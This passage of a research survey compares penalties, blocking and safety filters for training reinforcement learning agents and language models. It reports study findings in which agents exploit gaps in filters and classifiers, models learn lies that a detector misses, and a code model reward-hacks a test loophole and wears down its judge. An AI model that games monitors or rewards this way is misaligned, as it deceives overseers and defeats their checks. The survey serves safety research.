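The theorem as printed has its inequality sign reversed. For ε = 5%, N = 25 and d = 0.1, the bound is 23%. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound of ε + d, or 15%. The alarm is already fixed when the new violation occurs, so moving 10% of the probability elsewhere can raise the miss rate by at most 10 percentage points. Neither bound helps much with a trained agent, since nobody knows d before training. If the agent avoids every alarm, d is at least 0.95.

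### Repairs and their cost in labels

The obvious fix is to collect new violations each time the policy changes and set the threshold again. This takes more runs as the agent becomes safer. A policy that crashes in half its runs yields 19 crashes in about 38 runs, while one that crashes once in 1,000 runs needs about 19,000. If a person has to watch every run, few designers could do this even once.

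Recalibration takes fewer runs when every run supplies an example, whether or not anything goes wrong. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) study a simulated car that must keep clear of a pedestrian who reacts to it. They calibrate the error in the pedestrian's predicted path, which they can measure on every run. After each change of plan, they collect 1,000 new runs, or 200 in a second task with drones.

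The new data come from runs under the car's old plan, and switching to a new plan could shift the pedestrian's path. The researchers therefore add an allowance for the largest shift the change could cause. Suppose the old safety margin was 2 metres, the new runs suggest 1 metre, and each metre of change in the margin can increase the error by at most 0.3 metres. The smallest margin that covers both the new estimate and the allowance is about 1.23 metres. This is 0.77 metres less than the old margin, so the allowance is 0.3 × 0.77, or about 0.23 metres.

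With the allowance, the predictions covered the pedestrian's true path at least 90% of the time, which was the target. When the researchers recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and then recovered. Coverage dropped sharply and stayed low when they calibrated only once.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how stale calibration can fail. The designer sets a new controller's safety margin using runs collected under another policy, all of which were safe. The new controller's model has the effect of its actions backwards, so the margin makes it push harder in the wrong direction, and the system leaves the safe region in every run. In a less contrived test, a simulated vehicle crossed a maze, with 200 new runs per round and a target coverage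 of 90%. Coverage was 66.8% with a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration alone and 99.8% with both recalibration and the allowance. The lost coverage did no harm in this test, since the vehicle hit nothing under any of the three methods.

The allowance depends on knowing how strongly the environment reacts to a change of policy. It also depends on the policy changing gradually, and a reinforcement learning agent's policy may not.

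Reweighting the old examples requires no new labels. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, give more weight to the cases that the new policy will meet more often. They tested this on 192 recorded movements of a robot arm by changing how often each one came up. Under the strongest change, prediction sets meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 55.0%, and reweighting raised this to 90.9%. But a few cases had most of the weight, so the 500 calibration samples were only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones. At that rate, 50 unsafe examples would be as informative as about seven, and the lowest miss rate a designer could guarantee would rise from 2% to roughly 12%. Capping the weights at five made the samples more informative but reduced coverage to 83.8%. Reweighting also can't help with a violation that the old policy never committed, because there is no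 example to reweight.

Prinster and colleagues instead limit how much the policy can change. They start from a policy known to be safe and cap the factor by which the new policy can make any action more likely, using the safe policy's data to calculate the cap. This keeps the expected rate of violations within a chosen limit and needs no additional labels. However, the agent can't move far from the safe policy until it has collected more data. They tested the method on tasks such as designing biological molecules, where each decision is separate, so it does not yet cover sequences of dependent actions, such as those in a long drive.

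The drone study's solution leaves the original policy unchanged until the planned path enters the suspected region, then steers towards a recorded safe flight. Up to the alarm, the drone visits the same states as before, so the certificate remains valid without new labels. The crash rate fell from 52% to 14% over 50 runs, while penalising the region had left it at 30% over the same runs. That is above the 5.2% expected if every alarm led to a rescue, though the rate came close to 5.2% over larger sets of runs. The researchers also tested the method on a real drone. One of them had stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights, and in 30 real flights around a table, a ladder and a gate, the drone avoided some of the behaviour that had led to those stops, such as flying through the ladder.

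## Penalising compared with blocking: human oversight in Atari games

In the drone study, taking control near danger prevented more crashes than penalising the planner did. Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans had compared blocking with penalties for reinforcement learning agents in *Trial without Error* (2017). They wanted an agent to learn a task without causing any catastrophes. An agent that learns only from penalties has to make mistakes first, so a person watched the agent and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect.

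*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had described the idea for problems with few states. A program keeps a list of the actions that the person blocks, and the person can stop watching once the list is complete. A video game has too many states for such a list, so Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate the person.

### Four and a half hours of oversight

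Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one for each of three games. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Training had three phases:

1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty.
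2. A neural network learned to reproduce these decisions.
3. The network took over from the person and kept blocking and penalising for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

A comparison group started the same way but afterwards received only the penalties, with no blocking. The penalty exceeded the best return that agents had achieved by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner.

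Without any oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties alone prevented most of these, but the catastrophe rate didn't appear to be heading for zero in any game. Agents with a blocker had no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, blocking cut the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The blocked agents also improved faster than the penalised ones and scored much higher.

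### Why penalties never reached zero

In Pong, the size of the penalty can't be the explanation. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so results range from −21 to 21. A penalty of more than 46 is larger than that whole range, so no optimal agent would accept it.

To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophic action. They varied whether the agent's network kept learning and whether the agent sampled actions from its probabilities or always took the most probable one.

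| Attempts per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The rate fell only when the researchers switched learning off, and they concluded that the agent was forgetting what it had learned about catastrophes. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Random choice seems to matter less, though it accounts for the few attempts that remained after learning stopped. The zero in the table probably also depends on when the researchers froze the network, since a network frozen when that probability was 0.3 might have done worse.

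The blocked agent had no catastrophes only because the classifier stopped every attempt. It still attempted one about once in 80 episodes, so it had not learned to be safe.

These results are consistent with the theorems about penalties, because an agent whose network keeps changing doesn't follow an optimal policy for long. In Pong, catastrophes continued at a steady rate even with a penalty above the sufficient threshold, so a designer can't treat that threshold as a safety guarantee during training. The frozen agent that always took its most probable action behaved as the theorems predict, and Massiani and colleagues recommend deploying agents this way. However, this evidence comes from one agent in one game.

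The other two games are weaker evidence. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped every reward to 1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could not exceed the reward for a single hit. In Road Runner, the penalties were based on the overseer's decisions and later the classifier's, so any death the classifier missed brought no penalty. Forgetting may explain only some of those deaths.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

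Saunders and colleagues preferred false alarms to misses, because a miss by the classifier meant a catastrophe, while a false alarm only meant a replaced action and an undeserved penalty. They could set the threshold for blocking very low at first, so that the classifier blocked many harmless actions, and then raise it until the agent could learn the game.

The experiments also made the classifier's task easier by using only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the agent can always move its paddle up just before it enters the forbidden zone. The decisive error behind a lost point, however, may occur hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need skill at the game to spot it. Penalising requires a detector that recognises a violation after it has happened, whereas blocking requires one that recognises the mistake leading to it. These tasks are almost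 the same when the detection horizon H is a single step, so the experiments don't show how well blocking works when H is long.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to catastrophes that can only be avoided by acting earlier. Before each move, the program uses a learned model to simulate several steps ahead and applies the classifier to the predicted states. If the classifier detects danger, a planner chooses a different action. In five simulated tasks, this method led to fewer catastrophes than the alternatives, including a version of the original method. The extended method also needs a model that predicts the danger correctly.

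For Pong, the classifier learned from only 120 examples of catastrophes. Even if all of them had been available for calibration, conformal prediction could not have guaranteed a miss rate below 1/121, or 0.8%. The forbidden zone is easy to recognise, so the classifier missed no catastrophes, even when the researchers tested it on an agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

Road Runner's catastrophes were more varied, and an agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. An early classifier worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent began to die in situations unlike those in the training examples. The classifier missed these deaths, so they were neither blocked nor penalised, and the agent gained points from them. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting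 mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier. The average death rate then fell from 0.002 to a final 0.0001 per frame.

Human oversight is also limited by the time it takes, which is the time per frame multiplied by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. If the agent had already been good at avoiding the zone, and had tried to enter it only once per 100,000 frames, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the researchers estimated that oversight would take at least a year.

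Blocking can make examples scarcer. In Space Invaders, after the overseer had stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and never went under the other two. Waiting for it to do so would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

### SAILR: a small penalty for each override

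In these experiments, the agent always needed the classifier to supervise it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) prove a guarantee for an agent that trains with a blocker and then acts without one. Their method, SAILR, requires a backup policy that is likely to stay safe from the starting state, though it may be poor at the task. It also requires an estimate of each action's risk, which is the discounted probability of a violation if the backup policy takes over after that action.

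If the agent proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds that of the backup policy's choice by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes over. In the agent's training data, the episode ends at that point with a reward of −1, whereas ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This penalty is much smaller than many of the thresholds from Lemma 3.1, but it suffices because it immediately follows the mistake. An overridden action is worth exactly −1, whereas an agent that always picks allowed actions gets at least 0. Any negative reward would therefore deter an optimal agent, as long as every state has at least one allowed action.

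SAILR meets this condition when η is zero or more. The action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the backup policy's choice, so the rule never blocks it. In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues likewise never blocked the action with the lowest danger score. A rule that blocks every action above a fixed level of risk may leave no allowed action. Suppose the penalty for being blocked is 1, and one action earns 1 but leads to a state where the rule blocks everything, while the alternative earns nothing. At γ = 0.99 the first action returns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the agent takes it. If the block came 500 steps after the reward, the penalty would have to exceed 1/0.99^500, or about 152, to deter the agent. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, as in Lemma 3.1.

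The guarantee compares the trained agent with any other policy, such as the best safe one. It uses three quantities:

- ε is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible return in the modified task.
- P is the discounted probability that the rule would override the comparison policy.
- σ is the most by which an action's estimated risk can fall below the discounted average of the estimates one step later.

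Without the blocker, the agent then satisfies

loss of return ≤ 2P/(1−γ) + ε,

risk ≤ estimated risk of the backup policy + (σ + η)/(1−γ) + ε.

Unlike Lemma 3.1, this covers agents that are only nearly optimal. But ε is measured on the scale of the total return, which can reach 100 when γ is 0.99. An agent that falls short by 1% of that maximum has an ε of 1, and since no risk can exceed 1, the second bound is then useless. A larger penalty helps here. If an override costs 20 instead of 1, the last term in the risk bound shrinks to ε/20, or 5%. In exchange, the most that the agent can lose through overrides rises from 101 × P to 120 × P. (The published bound rounds 101 up to 200.)

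If the blocker's risk estimates can be wrong by up to δ, σ rises by as much as (1+γ)δ. At γ = 0.99 this adds 199 × δ to the risk bound, so the estimates must be accurate to about 0.00005 for every state and action to keep the added risk below 1%. With an error of 0.005, the bound reaches 100%, although an intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter figure of 50%. A classifier that rates even one certain violation as harmless has a δ close to 1.

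False alarms increase P instead. If the rule would override the best policy with 1% probability at each step, P is 0.50, the same as the weight of false alarms in the worked example. The agent could then lose about half the maximum return, though it may lose much less if another allowed action is nearly as good.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated robot that follows a circular path without leaving a narrower permitted area, and on a running robot that must keep part of its body within a height range. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than three methods for constrained problems, and its trained policies did well without the blocker. In some of these tests η was 0.08 or 0.2, which puts the risk bound far above 100%, so the low violation counts are evidence for the method but not for the bound.

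For the running robot, a blocking rule that looked only one step ahead prevented every violation in training, but the trained agent was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues suspect that no action was allowed in some states. With this rule, the agent became safe only when the penalty was fairly large, whereas any nonzero penalty was enough with a planner that looked 16 steps ahead.

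The model used to estimate the circling robot's risk had half the robot's true mass, which made the brakes seem twice as strong as they were. Violations accumulated during training, and the trained policy was less safe and earned less reward. Treating positions near the boundary as partly dangerous greatly reduced the violations. Like the low blocking threshold in the Atari games, this reduces misses but allows more false alarms.

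### A perfect filter costs nothing

Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that overriding an agent with a perfect filter doesn't reduce what it can achieve. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. They call an action safe if every possible outcome leaves the agent in a state from which it can avoid violations with certainty. They also assume that training starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter don't change over time.

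The agent then commits no violations during training, whatever actions it chooses. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter, under the same conditions. If the resulting policy's return is within ε of the best achievable with the filter, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return. Unlike SAILR, this method keeps the filter running after training.

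The last claim holds because the filter always carries out a safe action, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action. The two problems have identical Bellman operators, so they have the same fixed point and optimal values. The theorem doesn't require a penalty, so it requires no calculation involving H or the range of the rewards.

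On the toy road, at speed 4 with a gap of 10, a perfect filter turns every proposal into braking. The best return is 8.05, exactly what the best safe driver gets. An imperfect filter changes this in one of two ways:

- **It blocks safe actions.** A filter that allows for ice on a dry road still prevents every collision, but it makes the car slow down earlier and stop sooner. The best return falls to 7.00.
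- **It allows an unsafe action.** Suppose the filter lets the car keep its speed at a gap of 10, and only then applies full braking. The car hits the pedestrian on the fourth step with a return of 9.05. If the drive simply ends there, the collision pays better than braking in time, and the optimal agent exploits the filter's mistake.

The theorem gives no bound for either error. In the first case, the proof still shows that the agent does as well as the filter allows. In the second, a perfect learner is worse than an imperfect one because it is better at finding the gap in the filter.

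When Eisele and colleagues removed the filter's incentive to interfere less, the filter still prevented failures on the pole-balancing task, but its excessive caution made the agent perform worse.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles without hitting anything. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the two methods without a filter. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious policy, and accepted the action only if the car came almost to a halt without a collision. This filter allowed no violations in either task over five training runs. Agents with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of the agents without one.

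This is good evidence that a decent filter needn't hurt performance much. It doesn't test the theorem exactly, because a filter that requires the car to be able to stop within 100 steps may reject some safe actions. The accurate filter also checked actions in a simulator, whereas a real car would have to use a model. For the network-based filter, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. Outside a simulator, that search would itself cause accidents.

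Requiring certainty is also demanding. Eisele and colleagues allow random disturbances of any size, so they consider safety only with high probability and over a limited time. With such disturbances, there may be no state from which an agent is certain to stay safe, in which case the theorem does not apply.

### Blocking and penalising together

A penalty can be useful even when the filter makes no mistakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many different proposals then lead to the same action and return, so the agent can't tell a slightly unsafe proposal from a very unsafe one, and it learns less well. The common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents trained this way often do better than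 agents trained with a constant penalty or none.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, combined a safety filter with a penalty for corrections and tested this in simulation and on a small real drone. An agent trained without the filter followed its route poorly when they added it, because the filter kept correcting its actions. An agent trained with both the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and accurately. In theory, an optimal agent with both never needs correcting, because it can propose the corrected action itself and avoid the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed for agents trained in practice, and that an agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it. Penalising the actions a filter would correct, without blocking them, doesn't prevent violations during training.

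A correction penalty can't help with actions that the filter wrongly accepts, because the filter doesn't correct them. For those, the designer needs a penalty on the violation itself, triggered by a separate detector. In the toy example where the filter lets the car keep its speed, a C of just over 0.15 makes braking in time the better choice again. Without any filter, C had to be about 0.51, because the agent had more dangerous plans to choose from. Road Runner records every lost life, so a penalty tied to that record would also have applied to the deaths the classifier missed.

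## Penalties from imperfect detectors in language model training

Language models have no equivalent of Road Runner's count of lost lives, so a person or another model has to judge whether an answer is harmful or false. Any penalty therefore depends on a fallible detector. The problem is simpler than driving in one respect, because training usually treats a whole answer as a single action and scores it at once. The horizon H and the discount factor γ then drop out of the calculation, and the penalty needed depends on the rewards and the detector's errors.

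### A fixed penalty on average harm

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a network that predicts which of two answers people prefer. A method called Safe RLHF adds a second network, the cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is. It limits the average cost to d by adjusting a penalty weight λ during training. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fix the weight instead and maximise

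average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0).

The penalty applies only to the excess over the limit. To bound this excess, compare the policy that maximises the expression with the best policy that respects the limit. The compliant policy pays no penalty, so the penalised policy can be optimal only if

λ × excess cost ≤ reward of the penalised policy − reward of the compliant policy.

If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, the right side is at most R_max, so a λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the excess within ε. With rewards up to 1, a λ of 100 keeps the excess within 0.01. ROSARL derives its bound on additional risk from the same comparison.

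Pandit and colleagues state the theorem for rewards between −R_max and R_max. Two rewards in that range can differ by as much as 2R_max, so λ has to be twice as large as the published formula gives. Suppose R_max is 1, d is 0 and the model has two possible answers, a harmless one with a reward of −1 and another with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.15. For an ε of 0.1, the published formula gives λ = 10. The costly answer then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the harmless answer's −1, even though its cost exceeds d by 0.15, which is more than ε.

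The theorem limits the average cost. If harmful answers have a cost of 1, harmless ones have a cost of 0 and the limit d is 0.05, one answer in 20 may be harmful. Because the penalty is zero up to the limit, an optimal policy can take exactly the permitted risk, which a penalty on each violation cannot ensure. The cost is also only the cost model's estimate, so a harmful answer with a low score counts as safe.

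In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose λ by trial and error, without using R_max. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help, still scored as unsafe. At a fixed λ of 30, every answer scored as safe, but many were much less helpful.

Pandit and colleagues also changed the detector. Safe RLHF's cost model is trained on both safety labels for individual answers and pairs in which one answer is more harmful than the other. A set of K answers supplies K labels but K(K−1)/2 pairs. Pandit and colleagues argue that the pairs can outweigh the labels, so that a harmless answer scores as harmful because the alternatives were even milder. On 1,000 test examples, this cost model flagged all 534 harmful answers but also 422 of the 466 harmless ones. A new cost model, trained on the same data but with only the labels, missed 8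 harmful answers and flagged 22 harmless ones.

To separate the two changes, they trained a model with each combination and asked people which answers were safe:

| | Adjustable λ | Fixed λ on the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| New cost model | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The better detector alone helped more than the new penalty alone, and using both helped far more than the sum of their separate effects. In another comparison, on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new method to Safe RLHF in 59% of cases for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win.

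The results on jailbreak prompts are harder to interpret because the new cost model both provided the training signal and scored the answers. It scored 106 of 120 answers as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. On a different set of 1,000 answers from the trained model, the cost model classified 898 as safe, but people found that 56 of these were harmful. Even if all 102 answers it flagged were also harmful, it missed 56 of 158 harmful answers, so its miss rate was at least 35%. For answers from the Safe RLHF model, which was not trained against the new cost model, the same calculation gives at least 25%. Both rates are far above the 1.5% on recorded examples, although that test used a version of the cost model trained on different data.

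A designer can also apply the penalty when the model answers, by generating several candidates and choosing the one with the highest reward minus penalty. If at least one candidate is within the limit, the argument above bounds the cost of the chosen answer instead of an average. In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates per prompt, an expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. Generating more candidates does not always help, because a larger set is more likely to contain a harmful answer that the cost model scores as harmless.

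An average within a single answer can hide errors too. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a small model to reason like a larger teacher model. Each token (a word or part of one) gets a score, which is high if the teacher would have been unlikely to choose that token. If only the average score is penalized, the small model can make a serious error and offset it with predictable text. They instead impose a reward of −n from the moment the running average exceeds a threshold until the answer ends, much like the trap in Lemma 3.1. They prove that as n grows without bound, the optimal policy stays within the threshold with certainty, provided that the limiting problem has an optimal policy of finite value.

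This means that only earlier text can make up for an error, so later tokens can have larger errors. If all previous tokens have zero cost, the 5th token's cost can be up to 5 times the limit, and the 500th token's up to 500 times. The teacher's surprise is also only a proxy for bad reasoning, though Zimmer and colleagues found that the two were correlated in every run.

### Lies and a lie detector

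Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied the detection rate to learn how good a detector has to be. They define a lie narrowly, as an answer that contradicts information in the conversation. Their dataset has 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. The detector is a simple classifier trained on 5% of the examples. It takes as input the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model.

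In Cundy and Gleave's scenario, ordinary labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags the lie, in which case an expert reviews the answer. An unflagged lie has a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a flagged lie −1. They simulated the labellers' choices from these rewards, so a labeller picks an unflagged lie over the truth 73% of the time. (For a flagged lie, their formula gives 12%, although the paper reports about 5%.) They trained a reward model on these choices and then trained Llama on the reward model's scores.

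Consider a model that lies without adapting to the detector. If the detector flags a lie with probability q, the average reward for lying is

2 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 2 − 3q.

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, an undetected lie gets 2, and a flagged lie gets −1, so lying has a lower expected reward than telling the truth once the detection rate q exceeds one third. If a flagged lie instead got −P, the break-even detection rate would be 1/(P + 2), or 10% for P = 8.

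Keeping the trained models honest required a much better detector. Cundy and Gleave used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same request. When the detection rate was below about 70%, the great majority of answers were lies (an appendix puts the switch nearer 60%). At a detection rate of 57%, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies, compared with 8% at a detection rate of 95%. A model that lied without adapting to the detector would have earned an average reward of 0.29 at the 57% rate, well below the reward for honesty. But training moved the model towards lies that the detector missed, so the average detection rate no longer applied.

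The honesty at high detection rates also needs explaining, because an optimal policy would still lie whenever it could find a lie worth 2. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a good detector leaves too few unflagged lies in the data for the reward model to learn what distinguishes them. As the detection rate rose from 70% to 88%, the share of unflagged lies that one reward model recognised fell from about 55% to 35%, and the rate of lying fell from about 90% to 25%. They doubt that the reward model's weakness explains the whole drop in lying. Still, when they gave the reward model more precise training data, the switch to honesty required a higher detection rate. The models' honesty therefore seems to depend partly on imperfect learning, which is the opposite of what the penalty theorems assume.

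Random expert checks, like the spot checks on collisions, would catch every kind of lie at the same rate, so the break-even calculation would also hold for an adaptive model. In Cundy and Gleave's comparison, where only 10% of answers are lies, a cheap detector and the reviews it triggers use about as many expert labels as checking 15% of answers at random. At that rate of checking, lying would still have a higher expected reward than telling the truth under their reward values, but raising the penalty for each caught lie from 1 to 5 would be enough to deter it.

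Stronger KL regularisation, a penalty with weight β for moving away from a reference model's answers, also reduced lying. With a detection rate of about 70%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β rose. With a rate of about 90%, β mattered much less. This remedy requires the reference model to be fairly honest already. Cundy and Gleave doubt that it is practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models use ever lower values of β.

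The other was to replace GRPO with DPO, which learns directly from the recorded pairs and never tries out answers of its own. Lying then stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose only gradually as the detector got worse. For example, 15% of answers were lies at a detection rate of 82%. A model that doesn't experiment has little opportunity to discover what the detector misses, but it also tends to learn the intended task less well.

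False alarms did no harm in the main experiment because the expert cleared truthful answers that had been flagged. A variant counted every flag as a lie, which would save 48,600 expert reviews in a typical setup. If the detector flags a truthful answer with probability f, a truthful answer receives an average reward of 1 − 2f, and the break-even detection rate becomes (1 + 2f)/3. A false-alarm rate of 10% raises it only from 33% to 40%. The results resembled those of the main experiment up to a detection rate of about 90%, but lying increased again above that. The average rewards can't explain this increase. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms gave the reward model additional information about the detector. The evidence is preliminary, and a single trained model accounts for much of the increase.

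All these experiments use one dataset and a model that its developers had already trained to be honest. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Larger models made the detector more accurate, but they may also need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses.

### Random errors compared with real ones

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested whether the pattern of a detector's errors matters more than their number. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that gave some wrong solutions full marks. Using the loophole is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. They penalised answers that a detector flagged, and repeated each experiment ten times.

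Some of the detectors were simulated by randomly flipping a fraction of the true labels. A correct solution and a successful cheat each earned 3.5, and a flag subtracted 3. With a 90% accurate detector, cheating earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and earned 0.5 if it failed but the code ran. After penalties for false alarms, it averaged 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. On these figures, honest attempts earn more on average than cheating once the detector's accuracy exceeds 82.5%.

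One real detector was a much larger language model acting as a judge. Before training, it caught 67% of cheats and raised false alarms on 3.5% of other answers. At those rates, cheating and honesty earn almost the same reward, about 1.48 and 1.45. With a simulated detector of 70% accuracy, cheating earns much more than honesty, 1.40 compared with 0.65. The simulated detector nevertheless suppressed cheating at least as well as the judge, and most runs with the judge ended in cheating.

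The judge also became less accurate as the model trained against it. In three runs, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. This is another sign that different judges share errors. Stronger judges lost less accuracy, although all of the judges had performed similarly before training.

Making honest work more rewarding also reduced cheating. On the hard problems, the model solved about 20% when training began. At that rate, an honest attempt and a cheat would both have earned 0.8 on average, even with the 90% accurate detector. Without any detector, the model learned to cheat in all runs on the hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where it initially solved 49%.

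Wong and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty. A penalty of half the reward for a correct solution was too small to stop the cheating. A penalty of twice that reward suppressed it more effectively, but when the penalty rose with the detector's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers, much like the car that learns never to leave its parking space. When flagged answers were removed from the training data instead of penalised, cheating emerged in four of ten runs even with perfect labels, because the model still learned from failed attempts to cheat and from correct solutions that included such attempts.

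In another task, the model wrote short biographies and could get more reward by inventing facts. A stronger judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier subjects together cut the rate of answers with invented facts by 86 percentage points. A probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations, cut it by only 9 points. The probe detected 68% of false answers in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

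How a penalty enters training also matters. *Features as Rewards* (2026) and similar methods put a probe's score into the reward, while others adjust the model's weights directly to lower that score. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares the two. With the score in the reward, cheating stayed low in all three runs, and the detectors still flagged nearly all of 278 recorded cheats afterwards. With direct adjustment, the results were less reliable, and each run's detector no longer flagged any of the recorded cheats. In *Features as Rewards*, a model trained on probe scores to correct its own false statements made 58% fewer of them when it could choose among 32 candidate corrections. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false statements in the first place.

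### Learning from unreliable warnings

False alarms may do less harm to an agent that can reason about its warnings. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, a language model moves through small grid worlds whose visible reward sometimes conflicts with a hidden safety objective. It receives an unexplained warning after each dangerous step. After every three episodes, it writes rules for itself, which become part of its next instructions. Its weights never change, and the reward includes no penalty.

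With accurate warnings, the agent usually learned to act safely within one or two rounds. The study then added false alarms to between 5% and 50% of safe steps and told the agent that warnings might be unreliable. At 50%, the average score on the hidden objective fell by only 15% across five environments. In the worked example with the car, false alarms on 1% of careful steps made every penalty useless at a detection rate of 50%. The grid-world agent, however, can compare episodes. If it repeats a safe step three times at the 50% false-alarm rate, the chance of three false alarms is one in eight, whereas a dangerous step brings a warning every time.

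Results differed widely between environments. In two, the score did not fall at any false alarm rate, while it fell by 59% in one where the agent had to behave equally well with and without a supervisor. In a boat race, the agent went round the track the wrong way when the false alarm rate was 5%, but raced correctly at higher rates. This one failure raised the average loss at a 5% false alarm rate to at least 30%, twice the average loss at a 50% rate. The study suggests that a few false alarms mislead the agent without making it suspicious, but each run had only nine episodes, so the result could also be due to chance.

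The researchers did not vary the rate of missed dangers, which they expect to be more harmful. However, one comparison covers the extreme case, with an agent that read "No safety warnings" after every episode, as if its detector missed every danger. In the boat race, this agent usually started in the right direction, then used its reflections to pursue the visible reward and ended up going the wrong way.
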